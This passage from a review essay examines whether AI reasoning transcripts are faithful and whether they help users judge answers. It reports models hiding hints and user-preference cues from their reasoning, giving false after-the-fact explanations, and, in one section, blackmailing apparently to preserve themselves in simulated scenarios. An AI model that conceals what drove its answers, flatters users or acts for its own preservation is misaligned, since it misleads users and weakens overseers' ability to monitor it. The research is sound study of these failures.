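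When the models appeared to have used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent of the time. Some later papers give a lower figure, including *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of faithfulness research, which puts it at well under 20 percent for the same experiment. If the first two figures are right, this cannot be the overall average, so it presumably refers to particular hints or conditions. By any of these figures, the models left the hint out of their reasoning for most answers that followed one.

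Chance can slightly distort these rates, because language models choose tokens partly at random and some answers would have changed without a hint. Suppose 25 out of 100 answers change to the hinted option, 5 of those would have changed to it anyway, and 5 chains of thought disclose the hint. The raw disclosure rate is 5 out of 25, or 20 percent. But the hint caused only 20 of the changes, so the true rate is 5 out of 20, or 25 percent. A correction of this size matters when comparing models, but a low rate would still be low.

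A more serious objection is that the task was too easy to cheat on. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that a model can repeat a hinted answer without needing to reason about the hint in writing. The result shows that a chain of thought can omit the influence that decided the answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, where influences are usually less direct and problems often take more work.

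Training can produce the same kind of omission. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model that learned arithmetic from problems with hints, 75 percent of which were correct, so copying the hints was enough to score about 75 percent. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the hints even when they were wrong, but it seldom mentioned them. The paper calls this omission "a completeness failure".

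### Influences the user never typed

The people in these scenarios could see the hint because it was in the question. Assistants now also read emails, saved notes and search results, and users may not know what the assistant found there. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied this on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, all from 2026.

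The test questions were matters of judgement, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each came with a cue to someone's leanings, such as liberal or conservative. Some cues were plain summaries of those leanings, and others were raw material, such as Slack messages or a browser history, from which the model had to infer them. The cue was either in the user's message or in a tool result that the researchers had written in advance.

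Gema and colleagues counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. They did not count a mention of the cue alone, because a model can write that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side without connecting the two. They used only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the cue, to reduce the number of answers that would have been the same regardless.

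Between 43 and 58 percent of the answers followed the cue, depending on how it arrived. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. This difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

A model that rarely follows cues has little to disclose, so the researchers also combined the two rates. If f is the share of answers that follow the cue, and r is the share of those answers whose chain of thought records the decision, then the share of all answers with unrecorded tailoring is

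u = f(1 − r)

For example, if half the answers follow the cue and the text records the decision in 60 percent of those, then u = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, meaning one answer in five is tailored to the cue with no record of it. On every model, u was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues that came through a tool.

Telling the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. The gap between message and tool narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often tailored their answers to cues in the user's message without recording it. The figures also depend on another model's judgement of each text. A second judge found more disclosure for every model but the same pattern.

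The study roughly measures how much the chain of thought helps a reader. GPT-5.6-Luna, acting as the reader, had to pick out answers that followed a cue. Given the conversation, the answer and the chain of thought, it scored 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Removing the chain of thought lowered the score by less than 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came through a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker reader, gained slightly more from the chain of thought, up to 0.027. For both readers, most of the useful information was already in the conversation and the answer.

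Many people would welcome tailored answers about restaurants or holidays, but tailoring can mislead them on a contested question. Someone who asks for a fair assessment may read several paragraphs of apparently open-minded reasoning that arrive at the view they already held. If the answer agrees with them because the assistant read their email, they need to know that before treating it as a second opinion.

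### Asking for the reason afterwards

MYCIN answered a physician's HOW command by looking up the relevant entry in its history tree, but a language model writes new text when a user asks why it gave an answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both the original reasoning and the model's later explanation in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*.

The researchers used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, which for the scientists was Albert Einstein. In some runs, the researchers inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself. One "extreme" insertion was that the model must avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. A "plausible" one was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted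 his name.

Each of three models answered every request 100 times without an insertion and 100 times with each kind of insertion, for a total of 45,000 runs, 30,000 of them with an insertion. The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing, and counted a reply as disclosure if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Item on the list, no insertion | Item on the list, extreme | Item on the list, plausible | Disclosure, extreme | Disclosure, plausible |
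|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The insertions strongly affected the answers, but only about 8 percent of the replies after an extreme insertion disclosed it. The rest gave other reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Hao and colleagues report non-disclosure above 90 percent across 30,000 follow-up replies, but only half of those replies followed extreme insertions. After plausible insertions, the average disclosure rate was about 40 percent.

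The 40 percent may also be too low. The paper describes asking the follow-up question after each of the 30,000 runs, which would include runs where the item had stayed on the list. A model asked "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" has nothing to disclose if its list included Einstein. If every disclosure by DeepSeek-R1 came from a run where the item was missing, its disclosure rate for plausible insertions would be 35.3/56.4, or about 63 percent. For extreme insertions the rate would rise only from 5 to 7 percent, so that result is more certain than the one for plausible insertions.

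Hao and colleagues write that models "conceal" the influence, and found that activity inside Qwen3-8B during the false explanations partly matched patterns associated with flattery and, less strongly, dishonesty. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from the smallest of the three models. Training that discourages offensive statements might produce the same replies, since an honest reply would have to repeat a hatred of humans. That would also help explain why models disclosed plausible reasons more often.

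Whatever the cause, this experiment differs from the hint experiments because the inserted reason was in the chain of thought. Anyone reading the raw text would have seen it, and only the reply written afterwards left it out. The finding is therefore evidence against post-hoc explanations and, if anything, supports showing people the original text.

### When the text does the work

The same experiment is some of the best evidence that a chain of thought can affect the answer. Inserting one sentence made the expected item appear 56 to 93 percentage points less often. But a list of great scientists has no single right answer, so it may be unusually easy to sway, and inserted text may have more effect than text the model would normally write.

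The 2026 paper on inference scaling describes other tests, developed by Tamera Lanham and colleagues in 2023, of whether a model depends on its written reasoning. They asked for the answer without the reasoning, put mistakes into the reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If deleting or corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on it. The results varied widely between models and tasks.

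Difficulty seems to account for part of this variation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into chains of thought to see whether what followed would change, and found that the influence of the text depended on how hard the task was. The review mentioned earlier, *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, reports that the text affects the answer more in problems that need heavy computation and in models trained specifically to reason. This fits the explanation that writing out steps helps because a model may have to store partial results in the text when a problem is hard. It can answer an easy question without written steps, so any steps it does write have no effect on the answer.

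But even when a model benefits from writing more, the benefit does not have to come from anything a person can read. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler tokens in place of reasoning, which provide extra room for computation. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8 to 57.0 percent correct on one of two tasks and from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on the other, so some of the computation behind its answers left no readable record.

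*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that models often continue reasoning long after they have fixed on an answer, which the researchers call "performative". A reader of such a transcript would see deliberation when the model had already decided. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also found signs of this, but notes that models do change course partway through some harder tasks. It concludes that people should not assume the text reports, step by step, when the answer was formed.

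A correct answer does not guarantee sound steps, either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined grade-school mathematics, where the steps can be checked, and found that correct answers often came with invalid steps, especially on harder problems. Difficulty therefore makes a transcript more likely to matter but, in this setting at least, also makes its steps more likely to be wrong.

### What an omitted hint leaves standing

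Suppose a user tells an assistant that a low dose of a drug seems right. The transcript justifies a low dose on the grounds that the kidneys clear the drug and this patient's kidneys are failing, but does not mention the user's remark. Even if the model would have answered differently without the remark, the facts about the kidneys may be correct, and the model may have used them too. A hint experiment shows that the transcript is incomplete, but not that any step in it is false.

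When a question has a definite right answer, the reader can also check the argument for errors, because no valid argument leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If a hint leads a model to a wrong answer and the transcript gives a full argument for it, some step is false or does not follow. An expert could find that step without knowing about the hint, but a beginner usually could not. A transcript that skips the difficult part may contain no definite error to find.

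Checking the steps offers no such protection on questions of judgement. An argument about the refugee vote could contain only true statements and still be one-sided, because the cue affected which considerations got attention. Omissions are therefore most harmful on these questions.

It is tempting to conclude that a more faithful transcript would help users catch wrong answers. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, give a reason for doubt. They first work out which earlier steps logically support each step in a chain of thought. Then they measure how much the model's prediction of each step depends on earlier text, and split this dependence, D, into two parts:

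D = D₁ + D₂

D₂ is the dependence on the supporting steps, and D₁ is the additional dependence on the rest of the earlier text. The unfaithful share is D₁/D. Suppose step 5 follows logically from steps 2 and 3. If also knowing steps 1 and 4 makes step 5 much easier to predict, the model was relying on something the stated logic does not show.

In tests on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts, unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater model uncertainty, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was correct. So even a perfectly accurate faithfulness score beside each answer might do little to help users tell correct answers from wrong ones. MYCIN's faithful traces had the same limitation.

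The measure covers only how the written steps depend on one another, and other definitions can give different results. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to shorten their reasoning to save time and money. After this training, the text was mostly less useful for predicting a model's answers to related questions, but it still mostly revealed when something had influenced an answer.

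### What a summary adds to the problem

All these experiments examined chains of thought or replies, but users of the leading assistants mostly see summaries at best. Summarising can lose more information. Suppose the chain of thought mentions a hint in 25 percent of the cases where the hint mattered, and the summary keeps 60 percent of those mentions. The summary would then disclose the hint in only 15 percent of the cases where it mattered. A summariser that works from the text alone cannot recover an influence that is missing from the text.

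Summaries can also alter the reasoning they include. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared some hidden reasoning obtained from commercial models with the summaries that users see. For Claude models, the summaries were about a fifth as long as the reasoning. In a small set of examples checked by hand, some summaries presented a check of an answer as an independent derivation. One turned a tentative recollection into a definite value, and another covered only the end of the reasoning, which was about formatting and contained no mathematics.

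These changes make the reasoning look sounder than it was. A derivation shows how someone could reach an answer without already knowing it, whereas a check may show only that a guess passes one test. Removing a hedge is worse, since it can remove the sign of doubt that would have led a user to look again. MYCIN's printouts could also make a conclusion look too certain, but a physician could type HOW to find the weaker evidence behind it, while the user of a summary has no command to bring up the original transcript.

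According to Anthropic, the model that does the reasoning never receives the summary. A sentence in the summary therefore cannot have helped produce the answer, though it may accurately describe a sentence in the reasoning that did. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it does. Hao and colleagues excluded closed models from their study because they could not access the reasoning text, and anyone who wants to run a hint experiment on the raw reasoning of the most widely used assistants faces the same obstacle.

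## Whether readers can find the strategy in a transcript, 2025 to 2026

Reasoning transcripts can include statements of strategy, which MYCIN's rule traces lacked. Between calculations, the model may write that it will try a certain method first, that a result looks wrong, or that it should go back and check. Anyone can read these sentences directly, whereas Clancey had to reconstruct MYCIN's strategy from the order of conditions in its rules. The sentences help users who can pick out the ones that matter, and they explain the answer if the model relied on them to reach it.

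The following extract is invented. A child weighs 18 kg and should receive 40 mg of a drug per kilogram per day, divided into three doses. The syrup contains 125 mg in every 5 ml, and the user asks how many millilitres to give each time.

| No. | Sentence in the transcript | Kind | Strategy or execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'll find the daily amount first, then split it into three. | Plan | Strategy |
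| 2 | The daily amount is 18 × 40 = 720 mg. | Calculation | Execution |
| 3 | Each dose is 720 ÷ 3 = 240 mg. | Calculation | Execution |
| 4 | The syrup has 125 mg in 5 ml. | Fact | Execution |
| 5 | So each dose is 240 ÷ 125 = 1.92 ml. | Calculation | Execution |
| 6 | Wait, 5 ml holds only 125 mg, so 1.92 ml can't hold 240 mg. | Doubt | Strategy |
| 7 | I should find the amount in 1 ml before dividing. | New plan | Strategy |
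| 8 | That is 125 ÷ 5 = 25 mg. | Calculation | Execution |
| 9 | So each dose is 240 ÷ 25 = 9.6 ml. | Calculation | Execution |
| 10 | Let me check by multiplying back: 9.6 × 25 = 240 mg. | Check | Both |

A rule trace would have consisted of lines like sentences 2, 3, 8 and 9. The transcript also includes the reason for dropping the first result, and a nurse could apply the test in sentence 6 to a different drug. But sentence 1 gives the order of work without a reason for it, which is less than Clancey wanted from a strategic explanation.

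Real transcripts are harder to label. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), three people sorted the same 120 passages of reasoning using six written definitions. Any two of them agreed only about two thirds of the time, even with definitions, which users of an assistant don't have. A language model did the same task, and its disagreements with the human majority involved the boundaries between reasoning, planning, verification and finishing.

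### Which sentences change the answer

A long transcript can contain dozens of plans and doubts, and many of them lead nowhere. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence affected the final answer in 20 transcripts from ten hard mathematics problems. The transcripts averaged about 144 sentences, and half ended in a wrong answer. Calculations made up 33 percent of the sentences, recalled facts 20 percent, plans 16 percent, and doubts, including changes of approach, 14 percent. An average transcript would therefore have about 22 sentences of planning and 20 of doubt.

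To measure the effect of, say, sentence 13, the method works like this:

1. Keep the transcript up to sentence 12 and have the model continue from there to a final answer, 100 times.
2. Set aside the continuations in which the new sentence 13 means much the same as the original.
3. Have the model continue 100 times from just after the original sentence 13.
4. Compare the final answers from the two sets of continuations.

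The comparison uses a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both sets contain the same mix of answers and grows as the mixes differ more. The original sentence scores zero if the model reaches the same mix of answers with or without it.

Plans and doubts had larger effects than calculations and recalled facts, although calculations and facts filled more than half of the text. Self-checks also had fairly small effects. Plans and doubts had the same advantage in a second model. This makes sense, since a calculation mostly follows from the plan already in place, whereas a different plan can change the steps that follow.

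One of the problems is to find how many binary digits (bits) it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. The answer is 19, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The transcript starts towards 20, the obvious but wrong answer from counting four bits for all five digits, and the model's chance of ending up with the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model starts converting the number to decimal, and the chance rises sharply. It gets 419,430, calculates that this needs 19 bits, flags the conflict with 20, rechecks its arithmetic, and finally explains that leading zeros do not count.

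An older test, which makes the model stop reasoning partway and answer at once, would not have detected this. When stopped after sentence 13, the model still gets the problem wrong because it has chosen a method but not yet used it.

This is encouraging for readers looking for strategy in transcripts, because the most influential sentences belong to the types that a strategic explanation should contain. But the evidence comes from 20 transcripts from a model that is small by the standards of late 2026. It also concerns types of sentence, while a user has to judge particular sentences.

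*Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives an example of how hard this is. In a transcript for a competition geometry problem, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error may be in the coordinates of point A. A reader would probably give the two remarks the same weight. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52 percent to 94 percent.

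The paper calls this change a step's advantage:

A = Q − V

V is the chance of reaching the final answer from the text so far, and Q is the chance once the step is included. For the second remark, A = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. The researchers estimated these chances by having the model continue 50 times from each point. They called a step consequential if they were confident that it raised or lowered the chance by more than 0.1. In one small model's ordinary step-by-step answers, only 1.8 percent of steps were consequential, and the share was lower when the model reasoned at length.

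They then tested whether other language models could pick out the consequential steps by reading. The best untrained reader did better than chance but fell far short of what the noise in the measurements allowed. Training on labelled examples helped, mainly with wrong answers, so mistakes seem to be easier to recognise than good ideas. Of the half-percent of steps that the stronger trained readers rated most important, 55 to 60 percent of those in wrong answers were consequential, but only 8 to 16 percent of those in right answers.

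These readers were models, and people might notice things they missed. But users aren't trained on hundreds of transcripts with the consequential steps marked. According to *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, simple programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its text can predict the important sentences fairly reliably. A company could in principle use such programs to highlight those sentences for its users, who could not identify them on their own.

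The two sets of results partly disagree on which types of step matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, calculations and doubts were among the steps most often consequential when the small model reasoned at length and got the right answer. The measures also differ. A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero if the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent anyway. For example, a sensible plan that the model always adopts would score zero, though a reader might learn a lot from it.

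### Asking people which step was crucial

A 2025 experiment gave 80 people 50 multiple-choice questions about transcripts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for grade-school arithmetic problems. Each question showed a transcript up to a highlighted "target" sentence and offered four earlier sentences. Participants had to choose the one that, if missing, would have led the model to write a significantly different target.

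The researchers found the correct options by deleting sentences. Suppose the model M wrote sentence *t* after reading the question q and the earlier sentences:

sₜ = M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

They removed one earlier sentence, sᵢ, left everything else in place, and had the model write the next sentence again:

s′ₜ = M(q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₊₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Another language model rated from 1 to 10 how similar the two versions were in meaning and role. If the versions differed enough, sentence *i* counted as a cause of sentence *t*. Every question had one such cause among its four options.

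Across 4,000 responses, participants chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 percent. Having a scientific or technical background, using AI often, or being familiar with reasoning transcripts made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, so they were not rushing. Each question also included a hint, showing how the target sentence would begin if the crucial sentence were missing.

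Pooling their judgements helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was correct on 10 of those questions (40 percent). (The paper's abstract gives 42 percent, but no whole number of questions out of 25 produces that figure.) So readers often shared an interpretation of the transcript, and it was usually wrong by this test.

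It is less clear that participants missed the strategy. In one problem, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 percent of the price. The transcript correctly works out eight pairs at $8, or $64, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought the crucial step was the calculation of the discounted price, $3. The correct option was the transcript's opening, "Okay, let's see." Without those words, the model went straight to stating the total.

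"Okay, let's see" contains no hidden plan or fact. It may have had a real effect on the model, but the test can make a tiny effect look decisive because the researchers had the model always choose its most probable next token. Suppose the model would write "Wait" with a probability of 51 percent after the full text and 49 percent after the text without its opening words. Deleting the opening would change the probability by only two percentage points, yet the test would record a completely different sentence. Generating repeated continuations, as Bogdan and colleagues did, would have shown how small the change was.

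Another question has the opposite problem, because the deleted sentence really is a plan. The model is solving a problem about a woman whose download restarts from the beginning after 40 percent. In the crucial option, the model proposes breaking the problem into parts, and in the target sentence it asks whether she loses all her progress. When the researchers deleted the proposal, the model made it again in slightly different words. This displaced the target sentence, so the proposal counted as its cause, even though the model might well have asked about the lost progress a few sentences later.

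Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Thought Branches* by resampling until the deleted idea no longer appears anywhere in the rest of the text. They found that important planning statements tend to return after deletion, and that removing them completely has large effects. A single deletion is therefore a poor way to measure what a plan does. They also found that artificial edits to a chain of thought have small and unstable effects compared with letting the model write its own alternatives.

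The easy arithmetic may have made matters worse. The researchers chose it so that participants could concentrate on the links between sentences without special knowledge. But in an easy problem, most of the facts in the transcript are also in the question, so the model can recover a deleted fact from there. Wording and habit then have an unusually large influence on what the model writes next. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also found that fewer responses to easy problem sets had any consequential step, while responses to the hardest contest problems nearly always had at least one.

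Participants got 38 percent right on DeepSeek-R1's transcripts but only 21 percent on Qwen's, below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. The Qwen score suggests that participants were choosing sentences for sensible reasons and that the correct options often were not sensible ones. However, there were about 25 questions per model, so a few odd questions could account for much of the shortfall.

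The experiment is good evidence that people cannot tell from a transcript which earlier sentence caused a later one. It does not show that they fail to see a plan when there is one. A user deciding whether to trust an answer seldom needs to know which sentence made the model write "Wait", and finding a mistake would help them more.

### Finding a mistake in four steps

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested both skills on 50 people recruited from university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, and presented its work in six formats:

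- a direct answer
- plain step-by-step text
- step-by-step text with a score for how often several attempts agreed
- Plan-and-Solve, which states a plan and then carries it out
- Least-to-Most, which divides the problem into smaller ones and solves them in order
- Buffer of Thoughts, which shows a general template and then applies it

Each participant saw all six formats for each of three problems. For the first problem, they marked where the reasoning shifted to a new approach and which step led most directly to the answer. For the second, they looked for errors. The researchers had inserted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the texts.

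The table gives the main results. Agreement on the key step is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when readers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

| Format | Named a change of approach | Agreement on key step | Located the inserted error | False alarms on correct text | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48% | 0.34 | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 58% | 0.30 | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
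| Steps with agreement score | 45% | 0.37 | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 60% | 0.26 | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Least-to-Most | 56% | 0.19 | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 64% | 0.11 | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The first column shows the share of readers who named any step as a change of approach instead of answering "None" or "Not sure". It doesn't measure accuracy, because it counts these readers whether or not there was a change to find. Nearly half named a step even in the direct answer, which has little or no reasoning. The share was only 12 points higher for Plan-and-Solve, where the move from plan to execution is explicit.

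An explicit plan also did not help readers agree on which step was key. Agreement was modest for every format, and lowest for the two that divide the problem up or apply a template. Readers of these formats have more parts to choose from, such as a general step and the particular step that applies it, and either could reasonably count as the key one.

With plain steps, participants located 95.5 percent of the inserted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7 percent of the correct texts. With Plan-and-Solve, the most popular format, they located 57.1 percent and raised false alarms on 19.2 percent. Greater suspicion does not explain the extra false alarms, because more suspicious readers should also have found more of the real errors. If a located error counts as a rejected text, sensitivity (d′) is about 3.1 for plain steps and 1.1 for Plan-and-Solve. These estimates are rough because they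 count anyone who noticed an error but chose the wrong step as having missed it.

Those percentages rest on at most 50 judgements per format, divided between correct and faulty texts, so 7.7 and 19.2 percent are probably two and five false alarms out of 26. The gap in locating errors is too wide to dismiss for that reason. But for both plain steps and Plan-and-Solve, the errors came from only six problems, and Lim and colleagues had to insert them separately into each format. If the Plan-and-Solve errors happened to be subtler, that format would look worse than it is.

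Participants' opinions were usually a poor guide to their performance. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, they chose Least-to-Most more often than any other. They located 90.5 percent of the errors in it, second only to plain steps, but also raised more false alarms on it than on any other format. Participants may prefer texts with visible plans partly because such texts look well organised.

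This evidence suggests that people can be quite good at checking reasoning even when they cannot agree on its strategy. To find a false calculation, a reader needs only to check that each step follows from the last. That worked in Lim and colleagues' study because the texts averaged 3.79 steps. Their materials included nothing like the transcripts in *Thought Anchors*, which averaged about 144 sentences and contained false starts and abandoned methods. A text of four steps has hardly any strategy to find. Knowing the plan would help readers more in a transcript of 144 sentences, which is harder to keep track of and would take much longer to check line by line.

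### Plans and reasons without much effect

A plan that a reader finds in a transcript may still have had little effect on the answer. The hint experiments showed that transcripts can leave out a cause, while *Thought Branches* examines a reason that the model did write down. In simulated scenarios, models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves, and some sentences in their reasoning refer to self-preservation. When the researchers resampled those sentences, they found that the sentences had unusually small effects on what the model did next, even though they seem to explain the blackmail.

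*Legibility is Not Interpretability* found a related effect on ordinary moral questions. A small reasoning model judged 100 anecdotes whose narrators had, by strong consensus, behaved badly. Without a cue, 58 percent of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When a cue suggested that the narrator was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the cue 95 percent of the time, and only 15 percent of its responses contained a consequential step. The cue had usually determined the verdict before the reasoning began, so the choice and order of considerations in the text made little difference.

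A small effect does not always mean the reasoning was for show. If a model reliably solves a problem by the same method, no single sentence will change its chance of success, even though the model needs the method. The moral questions give a further reason for suspicion, because the model chose the answer the cue favored only 37 percent of the time when the cue was absent.

Reasoning transcripts therefore do contain strategy, which MYCIN's rule traces largely lacked. On hard mathematics, the plans and changes of approach often lead the model to its answer, and the main difficulty is finding the few that matter among dozens that look alike. On questions of judgement, the stated considerations may be easy to find but have had little influence on the answer. A user cannot reliably tell from the wording whether a stated plan or consideration influenced the answer.

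## Whether transcripts inform or overwhelm users, 2025 to 2026

A transcript could be useful if it helps people decide whether to accept an answer, even if they cannot tell which of its sentences produced that answer. Several experiments have tested this, and their results seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. Some measured effort, usually by asking people how demanding the task was. Others measured trust, through ratings or by counting how often people agreed with the AI. Only some measured whether people made correct decisions. A transcript may improve decisions even though it is tiring to read, and it may also increase people's trust while making their decisions worse.

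### Ten logic problems

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) measured effort, trust and correct decisions in one experiment. In it, 559 people in the United States solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI assistant in a window beside each problem. One problem quotes Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asks which of five other statements is most similar. The researchers chose problems on which the assistant was right exactly half the time, so anyone who copied all its answers could expect to score about 5 out of 10.

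One group saw only the assistant's answer. A second saw a short summary of the transcript, followed by the answer. The third saw the full transcript and then had to press a button to see the answer.

| Measure | Answer only | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
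| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

The full-transcript group solved fewer problems than either of the other groups. It also overestimated its score the most, because all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems and this group had solved the fewest. Reported workload hardly differed, but both groups that saw reasoning trusted the assistant more and enjoyed using it more.

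The length of the transcripts may not explain the lower score, because the groups differed in other ways. The other two groups used GPT-5, which reveals only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers gave the full-transcript group a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models scored 5 on the ten problems, but their wrong answers may not have been equally convincing. Another difference was the button, which Fernandes and colleagues meant to encourage people to think before they saw the answer. They argue that it should have helped, but it may also have led some people to leave the answer hidden and rely on a transcript they only partly understood.

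The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is fairer because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust but barely changed the score. Judging by the spread of scores, a true benefit of more than about a quarter of a problem out of ten is unlikely. The extra trust also did no measurable harm.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with the results using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

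BS = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer *i* as a fraction, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and leaving the slider at 50 every time would score 0.25. The average score was worse than that in every group: 0.289 with the answer only, 0.342 with the full transcript and 0.296 with the summary. People were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but neither the transcript nor the summary increased this difference.

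People's descriptions of how they used the assistant suggest why the text did so little. In the full-transcript group, 35 percent mostly took their answers from the assistant, and 31 percent let the transcript guide them through the problem. Only 21 percent worked out an answer first and compared it with the assistant's reasoning. Another 10 percent found the transcript a burden, including one person who asked the assistant to "dumb it down". In the summary group, 29 percent compared the reasoning with their own, and 28 percent mostly took the assistant's answers. The full transcripts overwhelmed some people, but more than three times as many mostly took the assistant's answers.

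### The effort of reading closely

People report much more effort when their task is to judge the transcript itself. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati showed 100 people five questions about events that overlapped in time, each with an answer and some reasoning. A quarter saw DeepSeek-R1's transcripts. The others saw summaries of under 100 words, post-hoc explanations, or steps guaranteed to be correct, which a program had built from the relevant facts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the summaries and post-hoc explanations.

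| Rating, out of 5 | R1 transcript | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Verified steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably averages, since the median of 25 whole-number ratings could not be 4.65. The raw transcripts received the worst ratings on every measure. Only 25 people rated each kind of text. The reported significance tests compare the transcripts only with the verified steps, but the gap between transcripts and summaries is also very wide.

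Readers saw more gaps in the transcripts than in summaries of them, which is odd because a summary must leave things out. But a summary can also omit the false starts and repetitions that make an argument hard to follow, so people may judge how complete a text is by how smoothly it reads. The ratings also cannot show which text would best expose a mistake, because the researchers had kept only reasoning that led R1 to the right answer. A post-hoc explanation may read well and still omit the real reason for an answer, as Hao and colleagues found when they questioned models about missing names.

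Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), who searched chains of thought for errors, described similar difficulties in interviews. They called the chains too long and repetitive, and several could no longer connect the premises to the conclusion when the model corrected itself or changed direction. One participant began the search with the plan, another with the main assumptions, and a third with passages where the model repeated itself. For *ReTrace* (2025), researchers watched four experts use early versions of a tool that displays transcripts as diagrams. All four read the summaries first and opened the details selectively.

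Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, uses cognitive load theory to explain the difficulty. The theory separates the effort a problem requires from the effort caused by poor presentation. In continuous text, readers must track facts, inferences and partial results while also checking whether each is correct. Participants found reasoning more useful and easier to use when it came in self-contained steps. This supports the explanation, although the evidence concerns participants' opinions and not the errors they caught.

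Workload barely differed in the LSAT experiment, perhaps partly because the questionnaire covered the whole session, and ten law school problems are demanding with or without a transcript. Participants could also skim, since Fernandes and colleagues only required them to answer the problems, whereas Bhambri and colleagues had theirs rate the text. Many of Fernandes and colleagues' participants left most of the work to the assistant. Long transcripts are probably hard work for anyone who reads them carefully, and a low workload score may mean that few people did.

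Session times do not show whether the transcripts informed or overwhelmed people. Sessions averaged 43 minutes with the answer only, 51 with the full transcript and 59 with the summary, even though the summary was shorter than the transcript. Both groups that saw reasoning also had to answer extra questions about it after every problem, which accounts for some of the added time.

### When the user knows more than the AI

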